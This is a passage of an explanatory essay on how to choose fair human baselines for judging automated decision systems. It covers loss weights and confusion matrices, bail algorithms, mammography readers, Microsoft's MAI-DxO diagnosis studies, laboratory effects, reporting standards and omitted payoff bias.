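# Choosing a fair human baseline for automated decision systems

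## What is being compared

An automated decision system is software that makes or recommends a choice about a case, such as whether to grant a loan, set bail or flag a scan. Lenders, courts, hospitals and AI developers often defend such a system by claiming that it decides better than the people who do the job now. To check that claim, researchers need a human baseline, which is the measured performance of people that they compare with the system's. The baseline stands in for the incumbent process, meaning the people who make the decisions today together with their tools, colleagues and rules. Even a carefully measured baseline can bear little resemblance to that process.

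In October 2026, Microsoft claimed that its AI system had correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In the system, called the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), several AI agents act as a panel of virtual physicians, gather information step by step and settle on a diagnosis. General physicians who could consult textbooks and online references correctly diagnosed 36%, according to International Business Times' *A New Microsoft AI Diagnosed 83% Of Complex Medical Cases* (2026).

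Those two percentages depend on several choices about the test. Without reference materials the physicians scored 22%, so allowing these materials narrowed the gap from 61 points to 47. The gap was smaller still on records of emergency admissions, where the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%, according to 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. That Korean news report also relays an objection from the technology outlet TechCrunch that the physicians in the test were internists and generalists, while real hospitals give cases this hard to specialists or teams. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) pointed out that the researchers used simulations, not real consultations. The percentage of correct diagnoses also counts all errors equally, whether they would have killed the patient or delayed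 a prescription by a week. None of these figures measures how doctors perform when they use the software.

### Prediction and decision

Comparisons between trained people and mechanical rules long predate AI. In 1954 the clinical psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a review of about twenty studies in which clinicians and a formula had forecast the same outcome, such as academic performance or parole violations. The clinicians always had the facts that went into the formula, and in several studies they had more. Yet the formula did at least as well in all but one study, and that one later proved to be a tie. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on the "hostility and disbelief" with which clinical psychologists responded.

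Later reviews gave clinicians little support. In a 1996 preface to his 1954 book, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl cited a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many studies) by William Grove and colleagues. Clinicians did better than the formula in at most 5 percent of its 136 studies, and the other 95 percent includes ties as well as wins for the formula. Research on predicting reoffending mostly fits this pattern. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated an experiment in which laypeople had matched algorithms and got nearly the same result, but the algorithms did better on three other datasets. The gap was widest when participants got no immediate feedback on their answers.

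All of this is strong evidence about forecasting. But after predicting that a borrower will probably default, a lender still has to decide whether to refuse the loan, which depends on how much risk it will accept and what else it cares about. A better forecaster may not improve any of these decisions. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose chance of default is above 20%, and a new model is much better than the loan officers at telling 2% risks from 6% risks. The model will have a smaller average error, but all of those applicants would get the loan either way.

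The comparison can also go wrong when researchers treat people's decisions as forecasts. A judge who imprisons a low-risk offender may be punishing a serious crime rather than misjudging the risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, their review of AI in the courts, warn against inferring a judge's estimate of risk from a sentence, since sentencing ordinarily also involves retribution and deterrence. Bail decisions allow a cleaner comparison. New York law requires judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court, as Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) note in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*. Where judges must also weigh other goals, a score that predicts reoffending better than they do outperforms them at only one part of their job.

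### Counting errors

Researchers score decisions with a confusion matrix, a table that sorts cases by the decision made and the outcome that would have followed without intervention. By convention, the positive decision is to intervene or refuse, such as by denying a loan, setting bail or flagging a scan. A false positive is a positive decision on a case that would have turned out well without it, such as refusing a loan to an applicant who would have repaid. A false negative is a negative decision on a case that turned out badly, such as granting a loan that ended in default.

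In an invented example, ten people apply for loans, and three of them would default if they got the money. A loan officer refuses six applicants, while an automated system refuses one.

| | 3 applicants who would default | 7 applicants who would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Officer refuses | 3 true positives | 3 false positives |
| Officer grants | 0 false negatives | 4 true negatives |
| System refuses | 1 true positive | 0 false positives |
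| System grants | 2 false negatives | 7 true negatives |

The officer is right about seven applicants and the system about eight, so the vendor could truthfully advertise 80% accuracy against 70%. Whether the system decides better depends on how bad each kind of error is. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, set the cost of a false negative at 1 and measure the cost of a false positive against it. That relative cost is the loss weight, written *w* below. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected loss of any decision-maker is

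expected loss = share of false negatives + *w* × share of false positives

where both shares are fractions of all cases. The officer's loss is 0.3*w* and the system's is 0.2, so they tie when *w* is two thirds. Now take a lender that loses 1,000 dollars on a default and forgoes 100 dollars of interest on a good loan it refused. Its *w* is 0.1, the officer's loss is 0.03, and the "more accurate" system is nearly seven times as costly. Somebody who thinks a wrongful refusal as bad as a default sets *w* at 1 and prefers the system, 0.2 to 0.3. These may well be different people, since false negatives in lending mostly hurt the lender and false positives the applicant, as D'Amour (2025) observes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*.

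When *w* equals 1, the formula reduces to accuracy, so anyone who reports accuracy alone has chosen that weight, perhaps without noticing. Accuracy can also mislead when bad outcomes are rare. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that if fewer than 5% of arrestees reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time.

The choice of denominator also affects the comparison. The system in the table has a false negative *share* of 0.2, because two of the ten applicants are false negatives, but a false negative *rate* of two thirds, because it misses two of the three defaulters. Published comparisons use both, along with the false discovery rate, which is the proportion of positive decisions that were mistakes. The officer's false discovery rate is 50% and the system's is zero.

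The loss weight also turns a forecast into a decision rule. For an applicant whose chance of default is *p*, the expected loss is *p* if the loan is granted and *w* × (1 − *p*) if it is refused. Refusing has the lower expected loss when *p* exceeds *w* / (1 + *w*). This threshold is about 9% for the lender with *w* at 0.1, and 50% for somebody who weighs the two errors equally.

A cut-off like this fixes the operating point, the trade-off between false positives and false negatives at which a decision-maker works. People have operating points too, though few could state them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe strict judges as accepting more false positives to keep false negatives low, and lenient judges as doing the opposite. The loan officer in the table is far stricter than the system, so the ten cases don't show whether the system is better at telling good applicants from bad ones. To find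 out, we would have to make the system refuse its six riskiest applicants and count the errors again.

Researchers often avoid choosing a cut-off by reporting the area under the curve, or AUC, which measures how well a score separates bad cases from good ones across every possible cut-off. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. One systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found values between 0.64 and 0.73 for six instruments that courts use before trial. AUC measures only how well a score ranks cases, so a court that uses the score still has to choose a cut-off.

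An algorithm's measured gain over human judges depends on which outcome is held constant. In 2018, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues simulated replacing New York City judges' pretrial release decisions with an algorithm's. Ludwig and colleagues report that this could cut detentions by up to 40% with no increase in missed court dates or crime. A city could instead hold detentions constant and reduce failures by up to 24.7%, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. Both figures compare the same algorithm with the same judges, and a government could choose either operating point or one between them.

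### Potential outcomes

No lender could fill in the whole table of ten applicants, because sorting them into the two columns requires knowing what each would do with a loan, including those who never got one. A potential outcome is what would happen to a case under a given decision, whether or not anyone made that decision. In the notation that Ben-Michael and colleagues use and D'Amour applies to lending, Y(0) is the outcome if the lender grants the loan, coded as 1 for default and 0 for repayment. Y(1) is the outcome after a refusal, which D'Amour sets aside because nobody can default on a loan they never received. The confusion matrix classifies every decision, human or automated, by Y(0). But a lender learns Y(0) only if somebody granted the loan, which statisticians call the selective labels problem.

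In studies in Meehl's tradition, the forecasts usually did not affect the outcomes. Students got their grades regardless of what the clinician predicted, and the researcher scored clinician and formula on the same known results. Parole was different because an earlier decision determined who could be studied: only released prisoners can violate parole. A study of parole violations can fairly compare forecasts for the people the board released, but it leaves out everyone the board kept in prison. That restriction is tolerable when comparing forecasts, but not when someone proposes replacing the board with the formula.

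Judging decisions by Y(0) alone can count a decision as correct even if it prevented nothing. In an earlier framework, Kosuke Imai, a coauthor of Ben-Michael's, and others sorted defendants by both potential outcomes. Preventable cases would offend only if released, risky cases would offend whatever the judge did, and safe cases would not offend at all. If a judge sets bail for a risky defendant, the confusion matrix records a true positive, although the bail prevented nothing. The same would happen if a doctor treated a patient whom the treatment could not help. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but accept it because analyzing both outcomes together needs stronger assumptions, and they wanted to make few.

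### Three arrangements

People can decide without the system (human alone) or after seeing its advice (human with AI), or the system can decide by itself (AI alone). Dyevre and Shahvaroughi stress that a result for one arrangement does not show how the others would perform. A score may outperform judges on its own but not improve their decisions when they receive it as advice, for instance because they disregard it.

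Ben-Michael and colleagues studied all three in a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a bail hearing there, a judge either requires cash bail or releases the arrestee on a signature bond, which needs no deposit. In a randomly chosen subset of hearings, the judge also saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal history. Seeing the recommendation raised the share of hearings in which judges' decisions agreed with it from about 70% to about 75%, but the misclassification rate was the same with the advice as without it.

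The algorithm alone tended to do worse than the judges, whether or not they saw its advice, and in particular it produced more false positives. Part of the reason is that it was stricter. Its recommendations would have meant cash bail in about 36% of the hearings, while the judges set it in about 25%, with or without the advice. A stricter decision-maker will usually produce more false positives, however well it ranks people. The finding also covers one score in one county and uses interim data, though the researchers got a similarly poor result when they replaced the judge with a large language model.

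A laboratory experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarize, ranked the arrangements differently. Participants who received algorithmic advice forecast better than those who did not, but both groups did worse than the algorithm. This does not contradict the Wisconsin result, because the experiment scored forecasts and the Wisconsin trial scored decisions.

Ludwig and colleagues allow for a large gap between advice and replacement. When they estimated the value of an algorithm for New York's bail hearings, they assumed that judges who used it would get only a quarter of the benefit of letting it decide, which they called a conservative assumption. The assumption can't be confirmed from past records, because nobody knows how judges will respond to a tool until they have it.

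Microsoft's scores of 83% and 36% are for AI alone and humans alone, respectively. The company is preparing a study in a Boston hospital to assess how the system performs alongside clinicians.

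## Choosing the people and their working conditions

Anyone who measures a human baseline has to decide whom to test and under what working conditions. A system may beat the average radiologist but not the best, or beat a radiologist working alone but not a clinic where two radiologists read every scan. The comparison that matters depends on what the system would replace.

### The average and the best

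Researchers usually compare a system with the average performance of the people in their sample. This comparison suits a plan to have the system decide every case. If staff receive cases at random, the average is the performance a patient or applicant can expect today, and the gain from switching is the system's score minus that average.

An average can hide wide variation. OBG Management's *Do radiologists vary widely in how they interpret diagnostic mammograms?* (2008) summarizes a study of 123 radiologists who read 35,895 mammograms of women with a sign or symptom of breast cancer. Their sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, ranged from 27% to 100%, with a median of 79%. The radiologists read fewer than 300 mammograms each on average, and probably only a small share showed cancer, so luck must explain some of the spread. Differences in how readily they flagged a mammogram as suspicious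 can't explain all the rest, because sensitivity varied substantially even among radiologists with similar false positive rates.

A system with a sensitivity of 85% would beat the median reader in that group and lose to the best ones. A hospital has good reason to compare the system with its best readers if it could send them its scans or teach the others to work as they do. But the top scorer in a small sample is partly lucky, and the best readers may not have time for every scan.

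Researchers can avoid choosing a single level of human performance as the baseline by reporting where a system falls in the whole range of human scores. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) would report the percentage of people a system outperforms. To test whether a system outperforms nearly everyone, they prefer the 99th percentile to the sample's top score, because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate. Their sample would represent all adults with at least a secondary education, which suits a question about general intelligence, but a bail algorithm should be compared with bail judges. A full distribution would also show which judges a court should not replace. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that about a tenth of the judges they studied did better than the algorithm when they overrode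 it.

### The process around the decision-maker

Few important decisions depend on one person. The public breast screening service in New South Wales, Australia, has two people read each mammogram independently. In *Screening Mammography*, Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) used the service's records to collect cancers that one expert had missed and a second and third reader had caught. If an automated system is compared with individual readers, each of these cancers counts as a human false negative, although the service found it.

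If two readers each catch 80% of cancers and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same cancer only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so together they catch 96%. A system that catches 90% would therefore do better than either reader alone but worse than the pair. Real readers tend to miss the same difficult cancers, so a real pair would catch fewer than 96%. The clinic would also recall more healthy women if it acted whenever either reader saw something suspicious. Researchers can't determine either effect from the readers' individual scores, so they have to measure the pair.

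If a bank reverses some of its wrongful refusals after applicants complain, a researcher who scores only the loan officers' first decisions will count errors that the bank later corrected. An automated system needs an appeals process too, and its cost belongs in the comparison. The Dutch government used an algorithm that wrongly flagged 30,000 parents for welfare fraud, and the parents had no effective way to challenge the accusation. The prime minister and cabinet resigned over the scandal. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) examined eight prominent prediction systems and found that none seemed to offer a satisfactory way to contest a decision. Providing one would mean explaining decisions and reviewing complaints, which would take some of the staff time that developers promise to save.

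### Simple rules and cheap repairs

A vendor's system may also have to beat a simple scoring rule, such as a count of missed court dates. If a rule that a clerk can work out by hand provides most of the system's benefit, the institution can get that benefit for very little money, and the people affected can see how the rule treated them. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that a linear model with two inputs did nearly as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in US courts that had access to 137 inputs. They also report that the credit-scoring company FICO chose simple regression models after finding that more complex ones performed only slightly better.

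Complex systems sometimes improve on simple ones. Ludwig and colleagues describe an experiment at seven colleges that had been assigning students to remedial courses by a single test score. An algorithm that used more background information raised the share of students placed in college-level English by 13.6 percentage points, and pass rates did not fall. However, an algorithm for predicting police misconduct made smaller gains over a simple count of an officer's past misconduct. Ludwig and colleagues expect simple data tools to spread and new algorithms to compete increasingly with them rather than with unaided judgment.

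New York City's judges had been receiving an algorithm's advice since 2003, so the existing process was a judge with an old tool. On recent data, the old tool would have recommended release for 31.7% of Black defendants and 41.1% of white defendants. The designers of the new tool set it to release as many people as possible without raising the failure rate, and it recommended release for about 84% of both groups. That is a rise of 40 to 50 points in recommended releases, but Ludwig and colleagues assumed that actual releases would rise by only about 5 points, because judges do not always follow the tool's recommendations.

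The hardest baseline to beat is the existing process after improvements that the institution could afford. News reports put the cost of the New York tool at 2.7 million dollars, and Ludwig and colleagues assume 4 million to be safe. A city could instead spend that money on helping defendants get to court, which Wang and colleagues suggest as an alternative to punishing people for a predicted absence. If that reduced missed hearings as much as the algorithm would, the algorithm's advantage over the unimproved process would be a poor reason to buy it.

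The same problem affects an estimate for emergency departments, where doctors decide which patients with chest pain need a heart test. Ludwig and colleagues calculate that Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people, could cut this testing by 34.7% with no loss of welfare. That figure combines the effects of two changes, using an algorithm to rank patients by risk and requiring a larger expected benefit before testing anyone. A hospital could adopt the stricter threshold without the algorithm, but its doctors would then apply it to their own, less accurate ranking.

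A developer could fairly object that critics can always think of a better process that nobody will fund. A reform of this kind should therefore meet the same standard as the system, with a stated cost and some evidence that it works.

### Whether beating the incumbent is enough

Ludwig and colleagues argue for comparing algorithms with the existing process as it is. They think human judgment, with its biases and inconsistency, is usually "such a low bar" that carefully built algorithms clear it easily. In the New York data, judges jailed about 10% of the many defendants who presented almost no risk. They also released nearly half of a group whose predicted risk of failure was as high as four in five. Ludwig and colleagues acknowledge the calls to overhaul bail but expect the existing system to last for the foreseeable future. In the meantime, ranking defendants by risk more accurately could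 reduce both jailing and crime.

They express the gain as the marginal value of public funds, a ratio that economists use to compare policies:

marginal value of public funds = benefit to the people affected ÷ (government spending − government savings)

Ludwig and colleagues estimate that each avoided jail stay saves New York City 34,500 dollars. They multiply 115 days by 1,500 dollars a day, then count only a fifth of the total because most of a jail's costs continue when one person leaves. With 1,000 fewer stays a year, the city would save 34.5 million dollars with a tool that cost 4 million. Economists call the ratio of benefits to net cost infinite when savings exceed spending, and it was infinite for all four algorithms that Ludwig and colleagues examined. They chose promising examples and concluded only that governments should test more algorithms, not that governments should deploy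 these.

Wang and colleagues do not think that such gains would justify the practice. They study what they call predictive optimization, in which an institution uses machine learning to predict a person's future and bases a decision about that person on the prediction. They gathered 47 likely examples from 387 articles, reports and web pages and studied eight closely, including COMPAS and the lending company Upstart. They checked these eight for seven problems, including poor proxies for what the institution cares about, training data from a different population, and the limited predictability of people's lives, and found full or partial evidence of every problem in all eight. In their 2023 draft, they call such systems "presumptively illegitimate", which puts the burden on developers to answer each objection before deployment. In the abstract of the version published in 2024, they say instead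 that the problems cause predictive optimization to fail on its own terms.

In one imaginary example, a state stops using age to decide who may drive. Teenagers instead take a driving test and receive a prediction of whether they will have an accident. The state expects 15% fewer accidents among teenage drivers and 10% more licenses than under the age limit. But wealth and neighborhood turn out to predict accidents, so the scheme disadvantages poorer teenagers, and families move house to improve their children's scores. Teenagers who fail can't appeal effectively because nobody can tell them what led to the refusal. The safety gain also shrinks, partly because those who pass take more risks.

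Several of the seven problems affect people too. Judges also learn about reoffending from arrests and struggle to predict individual lives, and Wang and colleagues accept that human judgment is noisy, costly and biased. Some of their evidence shows that a product performed worse than advertised, not that it performed worse than people. Epic, a large US health software company, claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for a tool that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A later study measured 0.63. Hospitals had good reason to feel misled, but neither figure measures how well their doctors spot sepsis without the tool.

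The two sides come closest to agreeing on alternatives. Wang and colleagues allow that a system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would leave its problems unsolved or cause other serious harm. Bail could meet that condition, since a court has to do something with each person the police arrest. The disagreement is then over whether reforming bail is a realistic alternative. Other uses have no human decision-maker to compare with the system. Wang and colleagues note that Facebook used predictions of suicide risk to refer users for welfare checks, and the natural comparator for that system is making no prediction.

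Ludwig and colleagues have the better argument where a decision is unavoidable and everyone agrees on the outcome, because refusing a more accurate system then means accepting more errors. But a lower error rate does not give a wrongly detained defendant any way to challenge the decision. Wang and colleagues would ask for more justification as the stakes rise and as people lose the option of going elsewhere. A travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday would therefore need very little justification compared with a court that detains people.

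### Conditions that tilt a result

Test conditions can determine whether a model beats the human baseline. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, had 153 people and 20 AI models answer the same questions about 960 images. In one condition, participants saw the image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question. In another, they read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked. Their accuracy was 67% in the first condition and 81% in the second. Thirteen of the 20 models were more accurate than participants in the first condition, but only six were more accurate than participants in the second.

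The questions had two possible answers. When the researchers restored the longer original answer lists for some of them, people's accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points and the models' by 18 to 26. The display also mattered. For V\*, a set of questions about small details in large images, the benchmark's creators had reported human accuracy of 98.95%, while Kang and colleagues' participants scored at most 61%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different items and formats, but some details may have been too small to make out on a fixed-size display. Kang and colleagues recommend letting people zoom in or, failing that, labeling the score as limited by the display.

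Burnell and colleagues want people and systems to get the same instructions, response format and tools, but identical conditions can still favor one side. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, point out that developers design most of these tests for models, so people may need a different interface to show what they can do. People also need enough time, suitable tools and a reason to try hard. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples of a good baseline, experts earn 200 dollars an hour plus bonuses for high scores, and have up to eight hours and internet access.

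Information is the hardest of these conditions to equalize. A doctor sees the patient and a judge hears the lawyers argue, while the system gets only what somebody entered in a record. A test that gives both sides only the record takes away information that people have at work. Ludwig and colleagues caution that this extra information may help people or distract them, and that researchers do not yet know when to expect each effect. The existing process includes the information either way, so a test without it does not measure how people perform in that process.

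The choice of cases can change how people compare with a system, even when the people work under their normal conditions. Screening finds about seven cancers per 1,000 women, so researchers who want a manageable study use an enriched set, in which cancer is much more common. In an invented study of 200 mammograms, 20 show cancer. A radiologist misses 6 of the cancers and flags 9 of the 180 healthy women. A system misses 2 cancers and flags 12 healthy women.

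| | Enriched study: 20 cancers, 180 healthy women | Screening of 10,000 women: 70 cancers, 9,930 healthy women |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 6 missed, 9 false alarms | 21 missed, about 497 false alarms |
| System | 2 missed, 12 false alarms | 7 missed, 662 false alarms |

In the enriched study, the system finds four more cancers than the radiologist and raises three more false alarms, so it makes fewer errors overall. At the same error rates in the screening program, it finds 14 more cancers and raises about 165 more false alarms. The system is then the better choice for anyone who thinks a missed cancer is at least 12 times as bad as a false alarm, which means giving a false alarm a loss weight below about 0.085 relative to a missed cancer. In the enriched study, it is better at any loss weight below 1.33. The calculation assumes that the radiologist behaves the same way in both settings,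 but a radiologist who notices that every tenth scan shows cancer may start flagging more scans.

### Microsoft's 2025 diagnosis study

Almost all of these conditions are relevant to the study in which Microsoft first reported results for its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) reported that the system correctly diagnosed 85.5% of 304 published cases, while physicians averaged 20%.

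The cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s clinicopathological conferences, in which doctors discuss an instructive and usually difficult patient. Earlier studies of language models also used these cases but presented each one as a complete summary. Nori and colleagues argue that such summaries can make a model look more competent than it is, because someone has already decided which questions to ask and which tests to run. Other researchers used easier cases from the journal's teaching platform.

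Microsoft's researchers therefore started the physician or AI system with only two or three sentences about each patient. The physician or system could then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case file gave out findings only on request. If the published case did not mention a requested test, the model made up a plausible result. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the model's replies flagged eight as potentially problematic, none of which gave away the diagnosis.

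OpenAI's o3, a language model, scored each diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as correct. MAI-DxO also ran on o3, so the scoring might have favored its answers. To check, company physicians graded 56 of the system's diagnoses and 56 human ones. They disagreed with o3 on only five, and in four of those they found its score too strict, so the scoring is unlikely to explain much of the 65-point gap.

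The baseline came from 21 physicians in the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen were primary care physicians and four were hospital generalists. They worked through a text chat and attempted only the 56 most recent cases, completing about 36 each, for 764 diagnoses. The headline result therefore compares a system's score on 304 cases with physicians' scores on 56. The AI systems tended to do better on the 56 than on the full set, so this mismatch did not favor the system.

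Nori and colleagues set no time limit but asked the physicians to complete as many cases as possible during the study period. The physicians spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case. Their average score was 19.9%, and the best physician scored 41%.

The physicians could not use search engines, language models or any other online medical source. Nori and colleagues explain that the cases are online, so a search could have turned up the answer. They also wanted to measure what the physicians could do unaided, and some search engines show AI-written summaries. Both reasons make sense for a test of knowledge, but the result doesn't measure medical practice, in which physicians consult textbooks, colleagues and electronic records, as the researchers acknowledge.

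The physicians worked alone, while MAI-DxO uses one language model to simulate a panel of five doctors, including one who keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, one who argues against the leading theory and one who objects to expensive tests. The version that scored 85.5% ran several such panels in parallel and used another panel to choose among their answers. But the simulated teamwork accounts for little of the accuracy gap between the system and the physicians, because o3 scored 78.6% with a short, plain prompt.

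The 85.5% version also ordered far more tests. Nori and colleagues estimated its costs at $7,184 per case, compared with $2,963 for the physicians. A cheaper version got 79.9% of cases right at $2,396 per case, so the system also outperformed the physicians at a lower cost. None of the patients was healthy, so the study could not measure how often the system would diagnose a serious disease in someone without one.

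Nori and colleagues ask whether an automated medical decision system should be compared with one physician or with a hospital's whole team of generalists and specialists. A generalist who suspects a rare cancer refers the patient to an oncologist, but their test did not allow referrals. TechCrunch made the same objection to Microsoft's October 2026 test.

In that newer test, access to textbooks and online references closed a little under a quarter of the gap between the physicians and the system. The 2025 study's ban on these references probably made its physicians look worse than they are, but it did not create the system's lead over generalists working alone. How the system would compare with a specialist or a hospital team remains unknown.

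The references people use at work now include AI. Nori and colleagues note that practicing physicians are free to consult ordinary language models, and where many do, a physician without one no longer represents the incumbent process. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, criticize the convention in AI research of calling a task solved once a system alone beats people alone. They want researchers to test people and AI together, at least for systems close to deployment, and to keep the cheaper solo tests for early screening. Solo tests can even lead to choosing the wrong model. Kulveit and colleagues cite work by Gagan Bansal and others in which making a model more accurate could leave its users worse off, because they found its errors harder to predict.

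### The laboratory effect

People may also behave differently simply because they are in a study. In *The "laboratory" effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008), nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had already read in the clinic, mixed with others they had not. In the clinic, they performed significantly better and differed less from one another than in the laboratory.

Software gives the same output for an image in a laboratory and in a clinic. If radiologists do worse in the laboratory, a study there will understate the human baseline without changing the system's score, so the system will look better against them than it would in use. Readers also vary more in the laboratory, which makes them look less consistent than they are at work.

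Readers do not always do worse in a test than in the clinic. Soh and colleagues had ten expert readers each reread 200 mammograms from their past work for the New South Wales service. The readers tended to score higher in the test than in their clinical work, although few of the individual changes were statistically significant. Soh and colleagues suggest that the clinic had an unfair advantage in earlier studies because radiologists there could use extra images or computer-aided detection, which they did not have in the laboratory. In the new study, readers had the same material in both settings, except in one version of the test that left out the patient's earlier mammograms. Their decisions in that version matched their clinical ones least closely.

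Part of the improvement may come from how Soh and colleagues chose the cases. They aimed for ten cancers that the reader had caught and ten that the same reader had missed, which fixed clinical sensitivity at about 50%. Readers who usually catch more than half of all cancers would probably exceed 50% at a second reading, even if the laboratory had no effect on them. So the study is weak evidence that radiologists perform better in tests than in clinical work, and stronger evidence that their test performance can come close to their clinical performance when they have their usual information.

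Researchers can avoid the bias of laboratory studies by taking the human baseline from decisions that people made on the job, or by running the comparison inside a working clinic, as the later mammography trials did. If they have only a laboratory study, they can judge the direction of the bias better from what information was missing than from the laboratory setting itself. A test without earlier scans, ultrasound or a second reader will probably underestimate how well the clinic performs.

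### What authors now have to disclose

Researchers often don't report these conditions, so readers can't judge them. Kang and colleagues checked 101 papers that had introduced image tests for AI models. Just over half had no human baseline, and another 28% gave a human score without the number of people it was based on. Only one paper gave a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues stress that the original studies may have been careful, but there is now no way to check.

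STREAM, a standard that McCaslin and colleagues wrote after consulting 23 experts, covers tests of whether AI models have dangerous chemical or biological knowledge. Its section on human baselines would also suit most other comparisons between people and automated systems. Evaluators can use it to grade a report, since it sets a minimum level of detail and a higher level for full credit.

| | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
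|---|---|---|
| People | Number and qualifications | How the researchers recruited them, including likely sources of bias |
| Results | Summary statistics for human performance | Uncertainty, reasons for the choice of statistics, differences from the AI's test |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | Incentives, time spent on a typical question, problems during the test |

A developer that reports no human baseline has to explain why and offer another point of comparison, such as a threshold set by a panel of experts. McCaslin and colleagues warn against relying only on comparisons with earlier models, because each new model can seem only slightly more capable than the last while the absolute level of capability becomes dangerous. They also warn that poorly motivated or badly equipped participants produce an artificially low baseline. This overstates a model's danger in a safety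 test and its benefit in a sales pitch. A developer that wants a model to look harmless has an incentive to compare it with unusually strong experts and report that it falls short.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three AI companies' model reports from spring 2025 against STREAM. All three reports included some of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few appeared in none of the reports. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer could earn full credit for an exact description of a poor baseline.

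Medicine has more established guidelines. *Frontier Lag* (2026) lists CONSORT-AI for clinical trials of AI, DECIDE-AI for early studies of decision support, STARD-AI for diagnostic accuracy and TRIPOD-LLM for prediction models that use language models. For comparisons based on images, Kang and colleagues would also report how long people saw each image, whether they read the question first, the display's size and resolution, how many people answered each item and how much they agreed.

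A developer who has to disclose the baseline only after testing can still try several groups of people and report the most convenient one. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a checklist that addresses this by asking evaluators to register their hypotheses, methods and decision criteria before testing. They should also record how they expect the system to perform against the baseline and how that expectation will limit their conclusions.

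## Choosing the outcome on which both are scored

A preregistered plan also has to name the outcome used to score the people and the system. That choice can determine which side scores better, even if the researchers picked the right people and gave them fair working conditions. The outcome may cover only one of the decision-maker's goals, or it may be a poor proxy for what everyone cares about. The records may also include a larger share of one side's errors than of the other's.

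### Several aims, one score

Suppose a judge has to detain one of two defendants and release the other. Ana has a 30% chance of missing her court date and a 1% chance of committing a violent crime before trial, and she is raising two small children alone. Ben has a 20% chance of missing court, a 5% chance of violence and no dependents. The judge counts a missed court date as a loss of 1, a violent crime as a loss of 10, and the harm to Ana's children if she goes to jail as a loss of 0.4. The judge therefore detains Ben. An automated system designed only to prevent missed court dates detains Ana.

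| Expected loss | Missed court date | Violence | Family hardship | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge (detains Ben, releases Ana) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.40 |
| System (detains Ana, releases Ben) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.10 |

On missed court dates, the system does better than the judge by 0.10. On everything the judge cares about, it does worse by 0.70. Economists call this distortion omitted payoff bias. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, trace it to developers who treat the predicted outcome as all that matters and so leave out other things the decision-maker values. When researchers compare a system with a human baseline, the bias works like this:

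true gain = gain on the scored outcome − extra loss on the unscored aims

In the example, that is 0.10 − 0.80. An unscored aim, however important, does not distort the comparison if people and the system serve it equally well. It does distort the comparison when people pay attention to it and the system ignores it.

The bias is a smaller problem for bail than for sentencing, where judges also weigh goals such as retribution. Even so, Ludwig and Mullainathan note that developers regularly build tools that predict reoffending for both.

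One remedy is to score both sides on several outcomes. If a system does better than judges on missed court dates, re-arrest and violence, no weighting of the three can reverse the result. The New York bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues made this check, but Ludwig and Mullainathan say it is not yet standard practice. The check also can't cover aims that nobody records, and a court file is unlikely to record what detention does to a family.

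Unscored aims can also be used to excuse errors, because a defender of the judges can describe any apparent mistake as a preference. The UChicago Crime Lab (2024), a research group that studied New York City's judges, acknowledges that outsiders do not know what each judge values. It counts a release decision as a systematic prediction mistake only if it comes from misjudging a group's risk of missing court, rather than from the judge's own view of who should face bail. A judge who releases many risky 18-year-olds may underestimate the risk, or may see it clearly and think jail is worse for the young, and the recorded outcomes are the same in both cases.

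Some departures from the prediction clearly don't reflect a hidden aim. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite a finding that judges in Louisiana gave sentences about 6% longer after the state university's football team lost a game it was expected to win.

### Proxy outcomes

Even when everyone agrees on a single aim, the records may not show whether it was met. Researchers then use a proxy outcome, a recorded outcome that stands in for the one people care about.

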